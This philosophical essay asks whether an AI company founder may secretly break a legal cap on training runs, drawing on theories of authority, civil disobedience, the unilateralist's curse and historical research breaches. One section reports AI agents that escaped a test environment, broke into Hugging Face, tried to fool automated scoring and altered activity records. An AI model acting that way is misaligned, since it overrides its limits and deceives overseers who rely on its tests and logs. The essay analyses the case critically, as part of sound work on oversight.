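The founder would lose this advantage by obeying the limit only when it seemed sensible, because the founder would then be relying on their own judgement again. Raz therefore thinks that an authoritative rule pre-empts other reasons, so a person should act on the rule instead of weighing it against those reasons. Similarly, someone who has promised to help a friend move house should not weigh the promise against a pleasant afternoon in the park. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, some philosophers doubt that this is always rational and would treat a command as an especially weighty reason that others can still outweigh. On either view, the founder needs more than a different opinion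 about the right number to justify breaking the limit.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. An AI founder might claim the same exemption, and could be right on a narrow technical question. But whether to exceed the legal limit also depends on what other laboratories will do if restraint breaks down, and the founder has a large stake in the decision. Many founders would consider themselves exempt, and some of them would be wrong.

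Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's test gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. A man might eat better if he obeyed his sister at every meal, but that would not give her a right to command him. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also rejects the test as an account of when a democratic authority is legitimate. If these critics are right, Raz's argument may give the founder no duty to obey the legislature. But if the founder's judgment is less reliable than the legislature's, relying on it would still be reckless when a mistake could harm strangers.

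The arguments give different answers when a law has different faults:

| If the restriction is | Equal say in making law | Fair play | Raz's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust | It binds unless it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights | It binds only if it shares benefits and burdens fairly enough | It does not bind a person who would act more justly by ignoring it |
| Undemocratic | This argument gives no duty to obey | It can still bind if others comply and everyone benefits | It can still bind if following it leads to better decisions |
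| Merely inefficient | It binds | It binds while the scheme remains worth having | It binds if the person would do worse on her own judgement |

The founder complains that the limit is too low, which makes the law inefficient. All the arguments for a duty to obey the law therefore tend to count against breaking it, although a great enough benefit could outweigh that duty.

### Why disobedience should normally be open

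Rawls wrote his theory of civil disobedience for a nearly just democracy, one whose citizens accept the constitution but still suffer some serious injustices. He requires the act to be public because he sees it as a form of speech. The person who breaks the law is telling the majority that it has violated principles of justice she shares with them, and she cannot persuade people who never hear of her act. Openness is also evidence that she is acting from conscience, which Rawls says is hard to prove to others and hard even to be sure of oneself. Accepting the penalty is further evidence of this, and it shows that she respects the legal system as a whole while opposing one part of it.

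In a democracy, disobedience should also be a last resort, after people have tried to change the law by lawful means. For Rawls, they have tried enough once the majority has proved immovable or indifferent. They need not exhaust every lawful means, since a person can always make another speech. In extreme cases, such as a ban on a defenceless minority's religion, members of that minority need not try lawful means first.

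The founder has more trouble with Rawls's restriction on the kinds of law that people may disobey. Rawls mainly has in mind clear violations of equal liberty and equal opportunity, such as denying a minority the vote. He would leave most questions of economic policy to ordinary politics, because the answers depend on statistics, speculative theories and hunches, and it is hard to keep self-interest out of them. The right ceiling for a training run is this sort of question. Some philosophers find Rawls too restrictive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Robert Goodin rejects the line between justice and policy as flimsy and thinks people may use civil disobedience against climate policies, for example. If Goodin is right, the founder could break the law over a badly chosen limit, but only as a protest.

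Rawls also warns that if everyone with an equally good case broke the law at once, they could damage a just constitution, and that the public can pay attention to only so many protests. Because people tend to overrate their own grievances, he recommends assuming that other groups' claims are as strong as one's own. So if the founder may exceed the limit because it seems too strict, every other founder who sincerely thinks so may too, and the limit would then hold back only people who were already cautious.

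Martin Luther King had reached similar views in jail, during a campaign against racial segregation. *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (King, 1963) lists four steps in a nonviolent campaign: collecting facts to establish whether there is injustice, negotiation, self-purification and direct action. In Birmingham, Alabama, the campaigners first negotiated with merchants, who promised to remove racist signs but left them up. In workshops, the campaigners asked themselves whether they could endure jail and take blows without hitting back. They also postponed their protests several times, partly because of a mayoral election.

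King thought people who break unjust laws should do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". He argued that a person who goes to jail for her beliefs can rouse the conscience of her community, and that public protest creates tension that forces reluctant officials to negotiate. He rejected evading the law, as diehard segregationists did, because he thought it would lead to anarchy. A secret training run doesn't appeal to the community's conscience or put pressure on officials to negotiate.

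King also had grounds for disobedience that the founder lacks. King calls a law unjust if a majority forces a minority to obey it but does not obey it itself, or if officials have denied the minority the vote. In some Alabama counties where most people were Black, no Black person was registered to vote. The cap on training runs binds everyone, and the founder can vote. King adds that a fair law can be applied unjustly. Police arrested him for parading without a permit, under an ordinance that officials were using to preserve segregation. One refused licence is not evidence that officials are misusing the cap in a similar way.

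Rawls distinguishes conscientious refusal from civil disobedience partly by its aim. A pacifist who refuses to join the army may not be trying to persuade the majority, and may have no hope of changing the law. The authorities normally know about a refusal, since they gave the order. People who refuse often do not have to try legal remedies first. A soldier who obeyed an evil order while waiting for an appeal, for example, would already have done wrong. Rawls calls secret refusal conscientious evasion, and his example is breaking a fugitive slave law.

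If the founder is sincere, the hidden run is conscientious evasion. But the fugitive slave laws could require people to help enslave someone, whereas the founder can train a smaller model and obey the cap without wronging anyone. Mara's position is closer to the soldier's, because her employer expects her to help break the cap.

### When secrecy is right

A strict rule of openness would have been disastrous for people escaping slavery. Under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who sheltered a fugitive risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine, and the fugitive could not testify at the hearing. Someone hiding a family could not announce it without helping to send them back. Henry David Thoreau openly refused to pay his poll tax and went to jail for it in 1846, but he was discreet about the fugitives he helped. Even King, who insisted on openness, wrote that he would have illegally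 helped Jews in Hitler's Germany, which he could hardly have done in public.

The philosopher Candice Delmas defends covert resistance in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). According to Crooked Timber's *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018), she thinks that the usual theory of civil disobedience mistakes the civil rights movement's tactical choices for moral principles, and that many acts of resistance have to be covert to work. She also argues that the usual grounds for a duty to obey the law, including fairness and the duty to rescue people in danger, can produce duties to resist serious injustice. Fulfilling those duties may sometimes require uncivil disobedience, which includes covert, evasive, violent and offensive acts. Although Delmas classes covert acts as uncivil, she does not assume that they are wrong.

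Kimberley Brownlee would call some of them civil, because she thinks a person can act covertly and still be addressing the public, as long as she takes responsibility afterwards. Edward Snowden, for example, secretly copied and leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, then identified himself and defended what he had done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other critics of Rawls make two further points: a protester who gives advance notice may enable the police to stop her, and nobody can reasonably expect dissenters to accept very long prison sentences. The point about sentences helps the founder a little, since the American bill would allow up to 20 years in prison.

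Rawls replies that someone who opposes a vague and harsh law against treason should not commit treason to protest it, because the punishment might be more than anyone ought to have to accept. She can break a traffic or trespass law instead. Similarly, the founder could refuse to leave the regulator's lobby, which would probably bring a much lighter penalty and would not endanger the public.

The founder could not easily rely on Brownlee's view by planning to reveal the run once it is over. Snowden's purpose was to get the documents published, and he needed secrecy only until then. The founder would come forward on about day 171, when the model already exists and the people it may endanger can only react. The founder could also easily drop a private promise to disclose if the model proved valuable. Late disclosure would still be better than none, because regulators could inspect the model.

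In *Disruptive Disobedience*, Edyvane and Kulenovic discuss the anonymous and covert disruption of institutions, which has become more common with political hacking. They think it fits badly into a framework that requires publicity and acceptance of punishment. But hackers who shut down a government website hide only their identities, since everyone can see that somebody has shut it down, whereas the founder also hides the act.

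### How a hidden training run differs from hiding a fugitive

The founder may defend hiding a training run from a regulator by comparing it to hiding people from slave-catchers, but the two cases differ in whom the secrecy protects. Hiding a fugitive protected an identifiable person whom the law itself wronged and who had no political means of defending herself. The founder's secrecy protects the company and the donor, and perhaps future patients if the model proves useful. Those patients' interests matter, but a law that delays a possible cure does not wrong them in the way that slavery wronged the people it held.

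The risks also fall on different people. Those who sheltered fugitive slaves accepted the risk of prison and fines, and the slaveholders lost only what they had no right to own. If the founder's model is dangerous, it could harm strangers who never agreed to the experiment.

Openness would have defeated the purpose of hiding a fugitive, and it would probably defeat the purpose of the hidden run too, because the regulator would stop it. But bank robbers also need secrecy, so needing it doesn't justify an act. The two cases differ in what the authorities would do with the information. Slave-catchers would have used it to seize the fugitive, which was the wrong that the secrecy was meant to prevent. An AI regulator would use it to inspect or stop the run, and other people have a legitimate interest in that check even if the limit is too low. Researchers could campaign to raise the limit without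 needing secrecy.

These differences do not rule out all secret research. Suppose a government forbade doctors to study a disease because it mostly killed members of a despised minority, and a few doctors secretly carried on with patients who understood the risks. Secrecy would protect the victims from the officials who had wronged them, and the people in danger would have agreed to take part. The doctors could defend their work on much the same grounds as someone who hid a fugitive.

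### The legal defence of necessity

In many legal systems, a hiker who broke into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard would have a defence of necessity, which can excuse or justify breaking a law to prevent a greater evil. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court listed four conditions for this defence. The defendant must have faced a choice of evils and chosen the lesser, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected the act to prevent that harm directly, and had no legal alternative.

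The *Schoon* defendants splashed fake blood around a tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador. The court ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking one law to protest against another law or policy. That ruling does not decide the founder's case, because the founder is breaking the law that he or she opposes, but the four conditions remain a problem. Disease kills people every day, so the harm is real and imminent. But the founder cannot identify a patient whose life this run would save, and could have appealed against the refusal or reapplied.

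A court might reject the defence even if the benefits were clearer. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), a group that supplied marijuana to seriously ill people argued that the patients needed it. The Supreme Court refused to create an exception because Congress had already decided that marijuana had no medical benefit that justified an exception outside government-approved research. A legislature that caps training runs and sets up a licensing system has likewise decided when the benefits justify the risks, and a judge would be reluctant to revisit that decision for one company.

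Brownlee proposes two legal reforms that would have courts consider more of these claims. The first is a necessity defence for civil disobedience that responds, reasonably and with restraint, to violations of basic needs or threats to them. The second is an excuse for defendants who can explain the deep and sincere convictions on which they acted. Under both, protesters would still face arrest and prosecution. They would get to explain themselves in court, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, whereas the founder hopes never to have to do so.

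### Does breaking the law for a mission corrupt judgement?

People who break a law for an important mission may find it easier to break the next one. Keeping the run secret has already required a front company, an anonymous donor and an engineer who wrongly believes it is licensed. If an auditor or a new employee asks questions, the founder will have to lie again or give up the project.

The most harmful belief behind secret work is that one's own work is too important for a rule that others should keep. A founder who relies on being the exception has to believe this, but someone who openly breaks a law she thinks unjust may believe that everyone in her position should be free to break it. The harm occurs even if the founder is never caught, because colleagues who know about the breach learn from it. An engineer who has seen the founder deceive a regulator for the good of the mission may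 hide a bad safety result from the founder for the same reason.

This is a psychological claim, and it is hard to say how large the effect would be in an AI lab. Some people break one law for a good cause and remain scrupulous about everything else. Obedience can also corrupt judgement. King wrote that he had almost concluded that white moderates, who cared more about order than justice, were a greater obstacle to Black Americans than the Ku Klux Klan. So the worry about habit gives the founder a reason for extra caution, but it could not justify obeying a seriously unjust law.

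If sincere belief in enormous stakes permits the founder to break the law secretly, then an opponent of AI who expects the model to kill everyone may secretly sabotage the company's computers. The founder would want that person to go to court or to the legislature instead, and the opponent could reasonably ask the founder to do the same.

### What the founder may do openly

The founder would first have to stop the run and tell the regulator about it. On day 60 it is only about 5% over the limit, so most of the breach has yet to happen. After that, several courses are open:

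- The founder can appeal against the refusal, or ask the regulator what was wrong with the application and submit a better one, perhaps with outside inspectors or a smaller run.
- The founder can challenge the law itself in court. This often requires no breach at all. The researchers in *Sandvig* sued before anyone had prosecuted them, and a refused licence gives the founder a concrete dispute to bring before a judge. If a court would hear only someone who had actually broken the law, the founder could announce a breach in advance and keep it tiny. A company that had reached the limit would exceed it with one more second of training.
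- The founder can publish the case for a higher limit, with evidence about what models of this size can and cannot do, and lobby legislators to change it.
- The founder can move to a country where the work is lawful.

These courses take time, but perhaps less than the founder fears. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year. If that holds, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP a year from now would achieve about as much as the secret run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the same number of lawfully bought chips, a run that began a year after the secret one would finish on about day 422, compared with day 171 for the secret run. Breaking the law would therefore save about 251 days, or a little over eight months. The wait would be longer if researchers made slower progress or if the law also restricted work on better training methods, and shorter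 if the founder won the appeal.

Moving abroad has some merit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually think that people outside a state owe it only non-interference, while its own subjects may owe it obedience. If a researcher emigrates openly, the new country can also set conditions and inspect the work, and the old one can object or negotiate. If the new country has considered the risks and licensed such projects under supervision, it is hard to see what the founder would be doing wrong.

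The objection to moving the research abroad is that a dangerous model trained there could harm people in the old country just as badly, and they passed the law to protect themselves. The founder may no longer have to obey their laws but still owes them reasonable care, and a project that defeats their efforts to protect themselves may even count as interference. If many laboratories moved to wherever the rules were weakest, governments would also come under pressure to relax their rules to keep them. So the founder needs a better reason for choosing a country than that it has not yet restricted the research. The move would also have to be lawful. Export controls can forbid taking chips or technical knowledge abroad, and this founder obtained the chips through a front company.

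## Whether one group may judge a risk that falls on everyone

The founder thinks the training run will do more good than harm. The regulator disagrees, and may well be mistaken. But many other companies could secretly exceed the same limit, and each would make its own estimate of the danger. If one of them underestimated it and went ahead, everyone would bear the consequences, including the people who had judged correctly.

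### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a problem even when everyone involved is honest and means well. They compare it to an auction in which each bidder estimates what the item is worth and the most optimistic bidder wins. If the bidders are right on average, the winner has probably paid too much. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that the other bidders may include everyone with any interest in the item. Similarly, when several groups can each start a project that affects everyone, the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

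Suppose N groups could start a project, and each will do so only if it thinks the project's value is above zero. The true value is V, which nobody knows. Each group's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is less than x. If V is negative, a group wrongly sees a gain whenever its error is larger than −V. The probability of that is

p = 1 − F(−V).

The project goes ahead unless all N groups avoid the mistake, so the probability that at least one group starts it is

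P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Now suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. One group wrongly sees a gain with probability 16%. The chance that five groups all judge correctly is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so at least one goes ahead with probability 58%. With ten groups, that rises to 82%. Each group is as careful as before, but there are more chances for somebody to make a mistake. A good project, with a true value of +1, would be blocked only if all five groups misjudged it, which has a probability of about one in 10,000.

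Real researchers do not make independent errors, because they read the same papers and rely on the same tests. An earlier version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, concedes this in a note but gives no figures. Extending the example gives the following probabilities of going ahead with the harmful project:

| Correlation between any two groups' errors | One group | Any of five acting alone | Any of ten acting alone | A majority vote of five |
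|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 58% | 82% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 54% | 11% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse. If the groups' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten groups are about as dangerous as four or five independent ones. But shared errors also make a vote less useful, because voting can't correct a mistake that all five groups have made.

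The founder can fairly object that the model does not quite fit, since other companies may agree that the run is worthwhile and hold back only because it is illegal. Their restraint therefore does not show that they think the run is harmful, though the regulator's refusal is more direct evidence that someone does. Another mismatch is that every group in the model cares only about the common good, whereas the founder has a company at stake.

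Informed people disagree enormously about the danger. Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Scher and colleagues took the danger seriously enough to draft a treaty against superintelligence. If everyone able to run a dangerous experiment acted on their own estimate, the people with the lowest estimates would in effect decide for everyone else.

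Such a decision can be hard to undo. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

### How a group can correct for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. The simplest way to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This will often settle the disagreement, though people who know all the same facts can still disagree.

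A group can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, by asking what the project is probably worth given that nobody else thought it worth doing. A sensible bidder does much the same when she offers less than her first estimate. Under one set of assumptions, each of four groups should act only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. In the example, this higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody starts the harmful project from about 50% to 9%, while a project truly worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

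A group can also keep its opinion but let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule for choosing who decides would help, even one that picked the tallest person. They prefer following existing laws or customs, holding a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, guessing how it would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for continuing.

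Mara's founder can't share evidence with other companies or hold a vote without revealing the run. The founder could privately raise the threshold for acting, or imagine a vote, but would have to guess how many other groups there are and what they think. Nobody could correct a guess that happened to favour the project. Deferring to the law would require no guessing, but the founder would have to stop the run.

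However, law only partly solves this problem. If each country makes its own rules, the country most optimistic about a technology is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse recurs among nations. The founder can truthfully say that a cap in one country does not protect the world. That is a good reason to want an international agreement, but a hidden run would make one harder to trust.

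### When deference blocks good acts

Much of what people now call progress began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a principle of conformity might well have done more harm than good if people had always followed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues' own example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought he should not leak them, so a vote among them would have stopped him.

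Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. They also suggest that past scholars were too deferential for other reasons, and that the curse partly corrected for this. Today's scientists win prizes for originality, so they may need more restraint than their predecessors did.

Neither reply shows that deference is right in any particular case. They also give a better answer to the Ellsberg example, which is to ask who should have a vote. Many members of the public would probably have wanted to see the documents, even if most officials did not. Widening the vote supports Ellsberg's decision, because he gave the public information about its own government. It does not obviously support a founder who hides a run from fellow citizens after they have limited such runs through their legislature.

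The founder has a stronger objection to licensing systems that let any one of several groups block a project, because this creates the same problem in reverse. Suppose a project is truly worth +1 and five independent bodies must all approve it. With the same errors as before, at least one will wrongly refuse 58% of the time. Even two bodies with a veto, such as the American and Chinese inspectors in the draft treaty, would block it 29% of the time. Legislators who take the curse seriously should therefore limit the number of vetoes and let applicants appeal, although they may reasonably accept losing some good projects where one mistake could be catastrophic.

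### If we stop, someone worse will build it

The founder could accept all of this and still argue that a careless or hostile rival will build the model anyway, so stopping would only give the rival the lead. This race argument can be good. If a reckless group were a month from finishing a dangerous system, and a careful group could finish first and use its own system to protect people, it would be strange to tell the careful group to stop. OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, makes a similar argument for its lawful work on hacking, saying that security teams need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

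The argument justifies breaking a restriction only if several things are true:

- A rival is likely to build the system soon if the founder stops.
- The rival's system would be more dangerous than the founder's, even allowing for the founder's haste.
- Finishing first would stop the rival or protect people from the rival's system.
- No lawful course would work as well, such as giving the government the evidence about the rival or asking for an emergency licence.

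People often misjudge the sides in an arms race, and even experts acting from conscience can do so. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

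Even when the rival is real and more dangerous, racing can increase the total risk. Let r be the chance that the rival's system causes a disaster and f the chance that the founder's does. Let q₁ be the probability that the rival builds its system if the founder stops, and q₂ the probability if the founder continues. Continuing lowers the risk only if

f + (1 − f) × q₂ × r < q₁ × r.

Suppose that the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the founder's has a 4% chance, and the rival has a 50% chance of building its system if the founder stops. Stopping then leaves a 5% risk. If the founder's success kept the rival from building anything, continuing would lower the risk to 4%. But if it only cut the rival's chance of building from 50% to 40%, the total risk would rise to nearly 8%, because either system could cause a disaster. To break even, the founder would have to cut the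 rival's chance of building to about 10%. The argument for continuing therefore can't rest only on the claim that the founder is more responsible than the rival.

Secrecy makes this reduction harder to achieve. Rivals have no reason to give up if they have never heard of the founder's model, and one that discovers a competitor has been cheating for months may conclude that others are cheating too, speed up and spend less time on safety. Rumours could have the same effect, since a company would firmly deny having a secret project whether or not it had one. Two companies that would both rather obey the cap could end up breaking it because each expects the other to. A company that works openly can let inspectors in and give its rivals a reason to hold back.

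The race argument is especially weak for Mara's founder, whose run is about the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A serious rival who ignores the cap could easily have a model that large already, and a rival who obeys it is not racing. The founder would need to show that this particular model gives people some protection that existing ones do not. (An engineer who says that someone else would do her job is making a related claim, replaceability, but about her own share in the wrong.)

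### Consent to a risk

Even if the founder has estimated the danger correctly, the people exposed to it have not agreed to it. A patient may refuse an operation that has a 1% chance of killing him, even when the surgeon is right that it is a good bet. People who might be harmed by a dangerous training run cannot refuse it if they don't know it is happening.

Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would be absurd, because hardly any useful activity could continue if each of 8.3 billion people had a veto. Driving to work puts pedestrians in danger, and nobody asks them first. But the risk from one careful driver is small, most people benefit from cars or deliveries, insurance can pay for many injuries, and lawmakers decide who may drive and how fast. A secret run that could cause a catastrophe is different, because lawmakers have refused permission and nobody could compensate the victims.

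Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argues that people who forbid someone to do something merely risky, such as an epileptic driving, should compensate that person for the resulting disadvantages. If he is right, the public might owe compensation to a researcher who loses her livelihood because of a ban imposed as a precaution, but this would not give her a right to continue the research.

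Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three people able to start a project favour it, but nearly all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They think it might seem morally better to count the views of everyone affected, though they leave the question open. A legislature is the usual way to do this. It can hear evidence from both sides, and voters can replace its members if they accept too much or too little risk.

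But no national legislature represents everyone a dangerous AI system could harm, so a licence from one government does not express the consent of foreigners, young children or people not yet born. If such a risk required a public decision by everyone affected, almost no dangerous research would be permissible, even under licence. A public decision is better understood as a partial substitute for consent, which governments can improve by consulting one another and agreeing on common limits. The founder's secret decision is a much worse substitute because it represents only the founder.

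A private person can sometimes act for others without asking them. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may grab the wheel, because there is no time for a vote and everyone on board would obviously agree. Neither condition holds for the founder, who planned the run, had time to apply for a licence, and knows that the public's representatives do not agree.

The founder may say that the public would agree if it understood the technology. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a related difficulty in their 2013 paper. Scientists who know how to make HIV spread through the air cannot hold an informed public vote on publishing the method without first revealing it. They could try to imagine how people would vote if they knew, which is sensible when the information is itself dangerous. The founder does not need to do this, because the founder could have told the public that the run existed and shown the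 technical details to inspectors in confidence. The founder might also add, correctly, that nobody consents to dying of a disease that AI could have cured. Legislators should weigh the harm of delay when they set the limit, but that harm does not entitle one company to set the limit itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, whose website people use to share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. The incident is unusually well documented, so it shows how people outside a laboratory can help find and correct the laboratory's mistakes.

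OpenAI had early warnings. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test in which agents were again exchanging messages, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Staff shut down and repaired an affected system on 5 July, but testing resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible had not grasped what the agents' communication meant.

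Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know about its own part. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff investigated and contacted Hugging Face. The next day, the two companies found that their evidence matched, and OpenAI issued a public statement on 21 July. In a comment published with that statement, Delangue said that AI safety won't be solved "by any single company working in secret".

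Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that most of the effort seemed to go into learning how the automated scoring worked so that the agents could fool it, whereas OpenAI had first said that the agents were after the test's solutions. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the activity records the investigators examined, and a laboratory relies on such records to learn what its systems did.

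The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They also agreed that the investigation would not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would be effective. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say these agents are often unreliable. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader criticised OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the American agency that investigates air crashes. However, when the investigators pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more, which filled some of the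 gaps.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its inadequate safeguards created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair-competition law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told state investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegations. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. If the state's figures are right, official questioning revealed many incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

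Now suppose agents escaped from a hidden project. Its alarms could still go off, though fewer people would be there to respond, and the victim could still defend itself. But the founder could not compare evidence with the victim, invite METR to investigate or answer an attorney general's questions without revealing the project. The founder might warn a software company anonymously about a flaw, or decide to confess everything. OpenAI risked embarrassment and a lawsuit by coming forward. The founder would also risk prosecution for the run itself, and so would have a stronger reason to stay silent.

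A promise from the founder never to release the model would not be enough. The first signs of trouble at OpenAI appeared during training, and the company never meant to release the model mainly responsible. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP may be far too weak to do anything similar, but outsiders cannot check that while the run is secret.

The incident also gives the founder some support. OpenAI was a lawful company with a security team and a safety committee, and it still missed the warnings. No law banned the research, although California now disputes whether OpenAI tested its models lawfully. A laboratory can evidently obey every restriction on what it may study and still put strangers at risk. But American law did not require a regulator to license or inspect the test beforehand, so the incident cannot show that licensing fails. It gives the public a reason to ask for closer supervision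 of lawful laboratories, but the founder is trying to avoid supervision altogether.

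## What happened when researchers broke the rules

Mara's founder expects that the secret run will do good and that people will one day admit the limit was too low. Other researchers have broken rules with similar hopes, and the best-documented cases come from biology and medicine.

The cases below are a biased sample because a breach that nobody discovers leaves no record. Historians know little about researchers who quietly broke a rule and did some good, or about those who did harm that no one traced to them. None of these breaches turned out to threaten everyone, as a dangerous AI system might, although fear of an uncontrollable germ was one reason for the rule in the first case.

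### The insulin gene in San Francisco

After the Asilomar conference of 1975, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) replaced scientists' voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research with guidelines for work it funded. Researchers put genes into bacteria using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Under the guidelines, researchers could use a plasmid only after an advisory committee approved it and the NIH director certified it.

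In January 1977 the committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but asked for more safety data before certifying it. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a US bioethics commission in 1997, describes what happened next. The news reached the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher there who had been in the country for six months, apparently took the approval as permission to use pBR322, and used it to clone, or copy, the rat insulin gene. A colleague made the same mistake with the growth hormone gene.

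At a laboratory meeting on 4 February, Ullrich and others learned that nobody had certified the plasmid. They made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had. The university's biosafety committee later found no satisfactory explanation for the continued work. By early March Ullrich had confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

The laboratory directors, Howard Goodman and William Rutter, knew of the breach by 4 March. Rutter telephoned the NIH's deputy director for science and later testified that he had worded the call to convey the breach without creating a need for formal disclosure. The two men agreed that the laboratory would destroy the clones, and Ullrich said he did so on 19 March. Nobody formally told the NIH or, at first, the university's biosafety committee. Meanwhile, Goodman was discussing the work with two companies.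 After calling one of them, Genentech, on 15 March, he wrote: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

The NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. By the researchers' account, Ullrich then repeated the experiment with it. They sent a paper to the journal *Science* just 21 days later. It appeared in June and named pMB9 as the plasmid they had used.

In 1995 a federal judge in Indiana, hearing the university's patent suit against the drug company Eli Lilly, concluded that the published data had come from pBR322. The DNA fragments in the article matched those from the forbidden experiment, and at least three of the four matches were unlikely to be coincidences. Lilly's expert, Walter Gilbert, was not a neutral witness, since he had led a rival group in the race for the gene, but Ullrich himself agreed that one match was very unlikely to arise by chance. The judge also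 found that the laboratory had destroyed the bacteria but kept the purified DNA. Rutter and Goodman denied keeping it, but in March 1977 they had sent each other identical registered letters saying that they were.

In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit overturned the judge's penalty. It held that a patent examiner would not have cared which plasmid the researchers used, so the false name was no reason to make the patents unenforceable. The court accepted that pBR322 "appears to have been used". It also struck down the insulin gene claims at issue, for an unrelated reason: the university had described the rat gene but claimed the human one too.

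The breach became public because of gossip. In May 1977 the head of the biosafety committee heard a rumour that came from a technician, but his committee never got the full story. In September Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, rang the NIH office in charge of the guidelines, which apparently knew nothing about the breach. He published his article on the 30th. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were questioning the group's speed, and that a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar work.

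At a Senate hearing that November, Rutter denied that commercial interests had played any part. The Indiana judge later found that he had not been candid. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

The NIH treated a lawful critic more harshly. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who called the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary, lost five months of work on it while officials investigated a missing document. Cook-Deegan reports that Thomas had misled a university committee to speed it up, but had followed the guidelines throughout. A researcher comparing the two cases in 1978 might have concluded that quietly breaking the rules was safer than complaining about them.

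The rule soon became less of an obstacle. The NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July 1977, after tests in Seattle found it to be among the safest plasmids available. Fears about recombinant DNA faded over the next few years. Yi (2025), a historian of science, finds that by the late 1970s complaints about regulation, patents and their effects on scientific competition increasingly overshadowed concern for safety.

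### Martin Cline's patients

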